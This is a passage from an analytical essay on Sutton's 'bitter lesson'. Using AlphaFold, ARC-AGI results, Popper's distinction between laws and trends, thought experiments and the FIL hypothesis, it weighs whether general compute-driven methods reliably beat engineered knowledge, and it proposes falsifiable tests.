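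Some people saw the importance of computing power in advance. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that AI researchers were neglecting it. The charge of waste is more reasonable because this argument was available at the time. But Moravec is easy to remember because he turned out to be right, and a fair judgement would also consider the forecasts that failed.

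Building knowledge into a system can still have been a reasonable choice even if general methods later did better. XCON saved DEC money for years, and Deep Blue's evaluation features may have helped it win in 1997. The argument that such work was wasted is strongest where researchers ignored general methods that were already competitive, as they may have done in speech recognition after the DARPA competition.

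Hindsight may also affect the proposed explanations. In Fischhoff's experiment, knowing the result changed which facts people considered relevant. Now that neural networks have succeeded, the falling price of computing looks like the obvious fact to have noticed in 1975. If progress in chips had stopped in 1985, historians might have explained just as confidently why it was a mistake to rely on future machines.

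### AlphaFold

Cases after March 2019 are better evidence, because Sutton could not have chosen them for their results. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before the answers are public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

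AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures, but its design also contained a lot of knowledge about proteins. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor with less of that knowledge in its design.

| Part of the design | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with related proteins | Central to the main network | A much smaller part of the network |
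| Building blocks | Rigid units and angles designed for amino acids | Positions of individual atoms |
| Rotation of the molecule | Built into the part that produces the structure | Learned from randomly rotated examples |
| Chemically impossible structures | Penalties during training | No such penalties during training |
| Molecules covered | Proteins | Proteins, DNA, RNA and many small molecules |

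AlphaFold 3 builds a structure by diffusion, starting with random atom positions and repeatedly removing some of the randomness. It was more accurate than earlier methods on many kinds of interaction between molecules. Its antibody predictions kept getting more accurate as the researchers used more computation to generate candidates, up to 1,000 random starts.

This fits Sutton's pattern, but the comparison is not a clean test. The designers had a reason unrelated to scaling for dropping the amino-acid units, since a drug molecule has no amino acids. AlphaFold 3 also had newer data. It still compares related proteins and contains operations designed for the geometry of distances between points.

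Removing structure also led to errors. On one set of small molecules, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one, even though the ranking of finished predictions penalized this error. The network also tended to predict compact structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape, so the developers trained it on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which handled those parts better. The newer system therefore gained some of the benefits of the older design through its training data.

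### The ARC-AGI tests

The computer scientist François Chollet proposed the first ARC-AGI test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), eight months after Sutton's essay. He wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, so he designed puzzles that a system could not solve just by recalling similar ones. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid.

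Chollet's puzzles are useful evidence because he chose ones that existing general methods were bad at, so the test was not selected in their favour. The results also show the early lead for engineered knowledge that Sutton's histories do not document. In a public contest in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The language model GPT-3 solved none when prompted directly.

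In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 76%, or 88% when given about 172 times as much computation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The later systems were tested on a different set of hidden puzzles from the one used in 2020, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

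The winning systems were general in the sense that they could also write essays and code, but they had some preparation for the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The systems had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is why Sutton doubts whether language models illustrate his lesson.

The foundation released harder puzzles in 2025 as ARC-AGI-2, and in March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive environments. People can solve all of them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) record how quickly scores rose:

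| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | Not compared here | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not compared here | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses it for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness adds features OpenAI designed to manage the information in front of a model. GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from the same day, so the 37-point gap between them is not a gain over time.

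Whether the higher score counts as a win for a general method depends on what those features contain. A way of managing information that works on any long task would be general, while one tuned to these environments would be closer to engineered knowledge. OpenAI says the model "saturates" the test. The foundation says it is not claiming that the model has reached artificial general intelligence.

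The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is strong evidence that general models were improving very quickly at unfamiliar tasks. It is weaker evidence for the bitter lesson, because none of these scores comes from a well-funded rival built on engineered knowledge. AlphaFold and ARC-AGI are also famous partly because of the success of general methods, so choosing them as examples brings back some of the selection problem.

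### A fair test

A better test would fix its rules before anyone knew the results:

1. *Choose the fields at random.* Researchers could sample from an existing list, such as the 18,797 occupational tasks that Mercor uses, and keep every task they drew, including dull ones.
2. *Define "general" in advance.* Judges could rate each system by how much code, data and design people would have to change before it could do another task on the list. They would do this before seeing any scores, and the rating would include the harness.
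3. *Give both sides comparable resources.* Each team would get the same budget for computing and staff, and each system would run at several levels of compute to show whether the gap was closing.
4. *Set a deadline and a winning margin.* The organizers could compare scores after five years and again after 25, because a general method that needs 19 years to overtake would look like a failure at the first comparison but not at the second.

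Historians could run a rougher version on past cases. *Computers and Thought*, a collection that Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited in 1963, covered chess, draughts, geometry proofs, symbolic integration and the organization of assembly lines, among other tasks. Following every task in the book to the present would avoid choosing cases by their outcome, though the judges would still know which methods had won.

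Twenty fields would be enough for a useful answer. If general methods won in 18 of them, the result would favour a 90% success rate over a 50% one by about 1,600 to 1. It would favour 90% over 70% by only about 10 to 1, so distinguishing "nearly always" from "usually" would take more fields.

The test could also help separate the explanations. If tacit knowledge is the main cause, general methods should do best where experts struggle to explain what they do. If the statistical argument is right, engineered knowledge should remain competitive where its assumptions are exact. However, a single language model might now win in most of the 20 fields. Those wins would share a cause, so they would be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent wins.

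## A law or a historical pattern

Even if a fair test showed that general methods had won in 18 of 20 fields, they might not have won under different conditions. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute plus general methods "keeps winning", but asks which problems this holds for. The answer depends on what kind of generalization the bitter lesson is.

### Four kinds of generalization

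The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished universal laws from summaries of past cases. *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) gives his example of throwing stones. "Every thrown stone follows a parabola" covers throws that nobody has made yet, while "every throw measured so far followed a parabola" only reports a finite number of observations. The bitter lesson could be any of the following:

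- *A strict law*: general methods eventually overtake engineered knowledge in every task, whatever the circumstances.
- *A conditional law*: they do so whenever certain conditions hold, such as growing compute, enough data and an engineered assumption that is partly false.
- *A trend*: they have been overtaking engineered knowledge for several decades, for reasons that may or may not last.
- *A coincidence*: they happened to win in several fields for unrelated reasons.

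We can distinguish laws, trends and coincidences by what they imply about situations that never happened. Suppose every coin in a jar is copper by coincidence. This gives no reason to think that a silver coin would turn to copper if someone dropped it in. But the law that copper conducts electricity implies that any coin in the jar would conduct if someone connected it to a battery. A trend supports counterfactual claims like this one only where its causes would still be present.

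In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper accused Marx, Mill and others of mistaking trends for laws. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes his example of a broken thread. Explaining why the thread broke requires a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a fact (someone hung two pounds on this one). Explaining a trend also requires laws and facts, and the trend can end when the facts change. Marx described a trend towards accumulating means of production, but Popper would not expect it to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly.

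Sutton makes a similar mistake in his essay when he writes that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", a phrase Nielsen quotes. Computing did become cheaper for decades, but only because companies kept finding ways to improve chips and customers kept buying them. Without the word "inevitably", the claim is about what happens if more computation becomes available.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes two more of Popper's arguments. The first is that astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, while human history is neither. The second is that nobody can predict what people will discover, because that would mean already knowing it. The second argument implies that the timing of the next win for general methods is hard to predict, since several earlier wins depended on an invention such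 as Monte Carlo tree search.

Hudelson argues that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible. Popper's objection is also weaker for AI than for whole societies. The history of AI has happened only once, but researchers can repeatedly train two competing methods with different amounts of compute. These experiments already provide evidence against the pattern being a coincidence, because they show that a method's design can change how much it gains from compute.

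### What each explanation would support

| Explanation | Where it supports the bitter lesson | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Tasks people do well but cannot explain, such as recognizing faces | Tasks people can describe fully, such as following a written procedure |
| Complexity | Open-ended domains with many rare cases, such as city streets | Closed tasks with compact rules, such as arithmetic |
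| Cheaper computing | Periods when computing gets cheaper | Periods when its price stands still |
| Researchers' incentives | Fields that reward quick results | Fields whose funders are willing to wait |
| Crossover argument | Tasks where the engineered method has a higher error floor or a worse scaling exponent, while compute and data keep growing | Tasks where the engineered assumption is exactly right and does not worsen the exponent |

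Tacit knowledge and complexity explain why engineered systems stall, while cheaper computing and the crossover argument explain why general methods overtake them. A prediction that general methods will win therefore needs support from both pairs of explanations. Face recognition had that support, because nobody could write the rules and both labelled photographs and computing became plentiful. A program that applies a company's expense policy has support from neither pair, because people wrote the policy and a simple program can apply it perfectly.

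Incentives explain only what researchers choose to work on, and that can change. If everyone followed Sutton's advice, researchers would stop building systems that plateau and get overtaken, even though the methods would work as before. A pattern caused by incentives would therefore be historical rather than a law of nature, since a law would hold whether or not researchers knew about it.

The crossover argument is the closest to a law, because its conclusion follows mathematically from its conditions. The argument was as true in 1950 as it is now. However, it does not show that any real pair of methods meets those conditions.

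### Computing frozen at its 1990 level

Popper advised imagining conditions under which a trend would disappear. The obvious one here is that computing stops improving, so suppose computers had stayed at their 1990 speed and price.

Without later gains in computing speed, general methods would still have had one of their victories, because speech recognizers based on hidden Markov models had already beaten their rivals in the 1970s.

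Chess is less certain. Price-performance grew about 90% a year, so a fixed budget bought about 90 times as much computing in 1997 as in 1990. If the number of positions grows sixfold with each step, a machine with a ninetieth of the speed searches about 2.5 fewer steps ahead, and Deep Blue would probably have lost. But Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. That computing would have cost about 13 times as much at 1990 prices, which a company could have afforded. Better software might therefore have beaten the world champion some years later, even at 1990 prices.

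Go and computer vision research would probably have developed differently if computing power had stayed at its 1990 level. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its training games, and AlexNet needed two gaming GPUs far more powerful than anything available in 1990.

Researchers in 1990 might not even have recognized the better methods. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the transformer and the LSTM cross at about 10^13 operations. A fast workstation at the time could do roughly ten million operations a second, or about 2.6 × 10^13 in a month. At that scale the two designs would have looked about equally good, if the curves hold so far below the range of the experiments.

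Engineered systems would still have stalled in this world, since experts would be no better at describing faces and XCON's rules would still need constant changes. But in many fields nothing would have overtaken them.

Even if compute prices had stayed fixed, researchers could also have used more compute by running calculations for longer. On the same hardware, a 625-fold increase, enough to reach the crossover point in the earlier example, turns a one-day calculation into one that takes 1.7 years. A patient government could have paid for a few such projects, but not for the thousands of failed experiments that usually come before a success.

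### Experts who can state everything they know

If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, engineered systems would stop falling behind general methods once every expert could fully describe their skill.

If people could state everything they know, systems built from that knowledge would do very well at tasks where human judgement is the standard. For example, if a native speaker could state everything that makes a sentence sound natural to them, that description would perfectly identify such sentences, and a general method could at best match it.

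Chess is different because people are not very good at it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* makes this point with the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best player in history but plays far worse than the best programs. A complete record of his knowledge would include his mistakes and lack whatever no human has discovered. Fast search could make up for some of this, but a program that learns from its own games would not be limited by what Carlsen knows, as AlphaGo Zero showed in Go.

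A complete description of a skill could also be impractically long. A neural network might need 100 million numbers to recognize faces. If an expert's description were that long, dictating it at one number a second for eight hours a day would take about 3,500 days. An engineer would have to start again whenever the task changed.

Tacit knowledge is therefore an important condition for the bitter lesson in perception and language, but the lesson can hold without it. General methods can also outperform engineered knowledge because experts are wrong or because the task keeps changing.

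### An exactly known symmetry

A strict law is hardest to defend when the engineered knowledge is exactly right. In the worked example with equal floors and exponents, the general method always needs 81 times as much compute to match the engineered one, so it never catches up. If compute grows fivefold a year, it stays less than three years behind, a delay many users would accept for a simpler system.

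The physicist Kyle Cranmer suspects that the penalty can be much larger. In the remark about lattice field theory that Nielsen quotes, he writes that learning without the built-in symmetry seems to take "much (exponentially?) more data and compute". His uncertainty about "exponentially" is appropriate, because Brehmer and colleagues measured a saving of only about 13-fold on their task.

Some researchers expect AI systems to stop relying on even exact knowledge. In *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the blogger linwk20 reports a prediction by the computer vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann that future systems will stop using explicit camera poses. A camera pose describes where a camera is and which way it points, and the geometry relating it to the image is among the best-established knowledge in the field.

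Sitzmann could be right even if the mathematics holds. The geometry is exact, but a system usually has to estimate the pose from blurred or incomplete images. If every later step depends on that estimate, any error in it carries through. A learned system could do better by avoiding the estimate, even though it gains nothing by relearning geometry. That would justify dropping an error-prone step, but it wouldn't show that correct symmetries lose their value.

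### A field where each data point costs a fortune

linwk20 adds that computation alone is not enough, because a system also needs data. In the last thought experiment, computing keeps getting cheaper but data do not.

In the earlier example of bias and variance, Method B assumes less than Method A and so depends more on data. Doubling the data would bring both to an error of 4.5. Suppose the original sample contained 100 clinical trials at $1 million each. Method B would then need another $100 million of trials to match Method A, however cheap computing becomes.

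Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made the case for models that contain human knowledge where data are scarce in a reply to Sutton in April 2019. He had worked on the problem for some time. Welling (2016), in *Deep Learning from Small Data*, listed three ways to get more from limited data:

- Combine neural networks with generative models, which describe how hidden causes produce the observations.
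- Use Bayesian methods, which keep track of how uncertain the network's parameters are.
- Build in symmetries, so that one example also teaches the network about its rotated or reflected versions.

Methods that use data efficiently have an advantage when data are scarce, but only some of them rely on engineered knowledge. A method that builds in a symmetry uses a fact about the task, while Bayesian methods are general and work much the same way in medicine and astronomy.

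In *The FIL Hypothesis*, Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to fields where data are slow to arrive. The feedback information loop (FIL) is the time a system takes to make a prediction, get it checked and learn from the result. They simplify this to the time needed for the check, since better algorithms and hardware can shorten the other two stages. They hypothesize that longer loops fundamentally limit purely data-driven methods.

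AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games, and a computer could score each one in under a second. Checking a recipe for making a chemical, by contrast, can take from an hour to several weeks.

| Time per check | A thousand checks, one after another | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | About 2,700 years |
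| 1 week | 19 years | About 19,000 years |

A laboratory can do better by running several checks at once. In Rozanov and colleagues' formula, a team that runs k checks at a time, each lasting τ, completes M = kB/τ of them in a period B. If each guess succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^M

For example, a laboratory that tests ten guesses at a time, with each test taking a week, can test 520 in a year. If one guess in 10,000 works, its chance of success that year is about 5%. If expert knowledge rules out enough bad ideas that one guess in 100 works, the chance rises to 99.5%. If each test took one second, the laboratory could test 315 million guesses a year and would almost certainly succeed with or without the expert knowledge.

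This shows why knowledge matters more when tests are slow, but the formula treats each guess as independent, so it leaves out what a system learns from its failures. Also, when tests can run in parallel, the limit is partly money rather than time. A thousand laboratories could finish a million one-hour tests in 42 days, which would cost $1 billion at $1,000 a test.

Systems can also learn from results already collected. Rozanov and colleagues count protein folding among the problems with fast feedback, but the feedback is fast only because scientists had spent decades measuring protein structures. They also discuss a model that learned competition mathematics by going through 817 examples 15 times, in more than 12,000 training steps. They say this would take too long if feedback took days. But a model can reuse a stored answer without checking it again. At one check a day, the 817 answers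 would take 2.2 years to check once, rather than the 34 years needed to run a new check at every step.

### The evidence for the FIL hypothesis

Rozanov and colleagues tested their idea on 100 tasks from KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on a GPU. Each attempt takes minutes to compile, run and measure. In the baseline, a model revised its code over several rounds of feedback. In the other condition, the model also got a prompt for the stage at which it had failed. The stages followed the order in which a programmer would work, first making the code compile, then making it run, then making it correct, and finally making it fast.

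| Model | Correct without staged prompts | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, with more training on code | 22% | 23% |

The prompts helped most of the models, but the comparison between the two Qwen models supports the bitter lesson. Without any staged prompts, more training on code raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 22%, twice the gain from the prompts. After that training, the prompts hardly helped. Rozanov and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the extra data might be impossible to get in slower fields.

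The experiment never compares short feedback loops with long ones, so it does not test the hypothesis itself. It also uses little engineered knowledge. When code failed to compile, for example, the prompt contained the error message and an instruction to think carefully about fixing it. A stronger test would delay the feedback by different amounts within a fixed time limit and check whether detailed advice from GPU programmers helped more as the delay grew.

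Sutton's answer to a shortage of data is to have AI systems learn from experience. He rejects training on text written by other models, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...*. Learning from experience works well for a robot that can try thousands of movements a day, but data remains scarce in a field where each experiment takes a month, so expert knowledge should keep its value longest there.

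### How far different researchers would generalize

These thought experiments rule out a strict law and make a coincidence unlikely. The remaining possibility is a trend, partly explained by regularities that hold only under certain conditions. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on that trend.

Sutton's essay makes the strongest claim, although he has since been more cautious. The best defence of his general advice is that it doesn't require the pattern to be a law, because a trend that lasted for decades and has known causes is a good basis for a bet.

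Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic. He suspects that hybrids often beat either pure approach, and says researchers have to find out by trying. The evidence from Deep Blue and AlphaFold 2 fits this view, but it doesn't help much in choosing a method. The conditions above make the heuristic more useful, because a researcher can ask how accurate the available knowledge is, how fast compute will grow and what more data would cost.

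*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* accepts the lesson but denies that it favours systems that do everything. It mainly argues that resources are limited, so a system that spreads them over unrelated tasks will do worse at each. Tasks trained together can even interfere with one another. The paper also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, but this is weaker support because the theorem gives every conceivable problem equal weight.

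Breadth can still help when tasks have something in common, as the paper acknowledges and as AlphaFold 3's wider range of molecules suggests. In any case, a specialized system is not a counterexample to the bitter lesson if a general method produced it.

den Hengst (2019), in another reply to Sutton, is more concerned with timing. He argues that practical, domain-specific work brought AI the datasets and funding it now has, and that hand-made features gave an early view of what data-driven computer vision could do. If so, the general methods partly owe their success to the approach they replaced. He concludes that researchers should consider what is useful now as well as what will win in the long run.

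### A version that could fail

The bitter lesson says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, so no counterexample can refute it. If engineered knowledge is still ahead after 20 years, or even 100, a defender can say that not enough time has passed.

The date also matters when choosing between systems. Suppose a system brings the same benefit every year, and its owner values each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's. The first 19 years, which is about how long the crossover took in the earlier example, then account for about 60% of the total value. An owner could reasonably prefer the engineered system even if they knew the general one would eventually overtake it.

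A testable version has to replace "ultimately" with a deadline and state the conditions. Here are two possibilities:

| | Weather | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model without physical equations will forecast temperatures three days ahead better than the best model that uses them | A network without built-in rotational symmetry will predict the forces on atoms at least as well as the best network that has it |
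| Compute | Equal budgets that grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 | Equal budgets that start at 10^18 operations and grow 2.5-fold a year |
| Data | Instrument readings only | The same 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations |
| Deadline | Forecasts for all of 2031 | End of 2031 |
| The claim fails if | Its average error is not at least 5% lower | Its average error is more than 5% higher |

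The weather claim tests the lesson in a field where engineered knowledge is good but incomplete. Forecasting programs use sound physics, but they divide the atmosphere into blocks and have to approximate anything smaller, such as an individual cloud. If those approximations severely limit how accurate forecasts can be, the learned model should outperform these programs. Restricting the learned model to instrument readings keeps the output of physical models out of its training data.

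The claim about molecules tests the strict reading, since Sutton included symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. The existing evidence is against the claim. Extending Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves over five years of this growth, about 98-fold, would leave the unconstrained network with about 26 times the error of their best symmetric one. But they did not test a well-trained transformer, so the claim could still prove correct.

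The measure matches the goal in both tasks, which *The Wrong Classroom* argues was not the case in chess. The learned weather model could specialize in weather as long as nobody gave it the physics. The organizers would also have to decide beforehand whether to let a team start from a language model trained on meteorology textbooks.

If budgets grew more slowly than the table specifies, the result would be void, because the claim applies only to growth at that rate. Before the test begins, a defender who expects the crossover to need 625 times as much compute should ask for a seven-year deadline.
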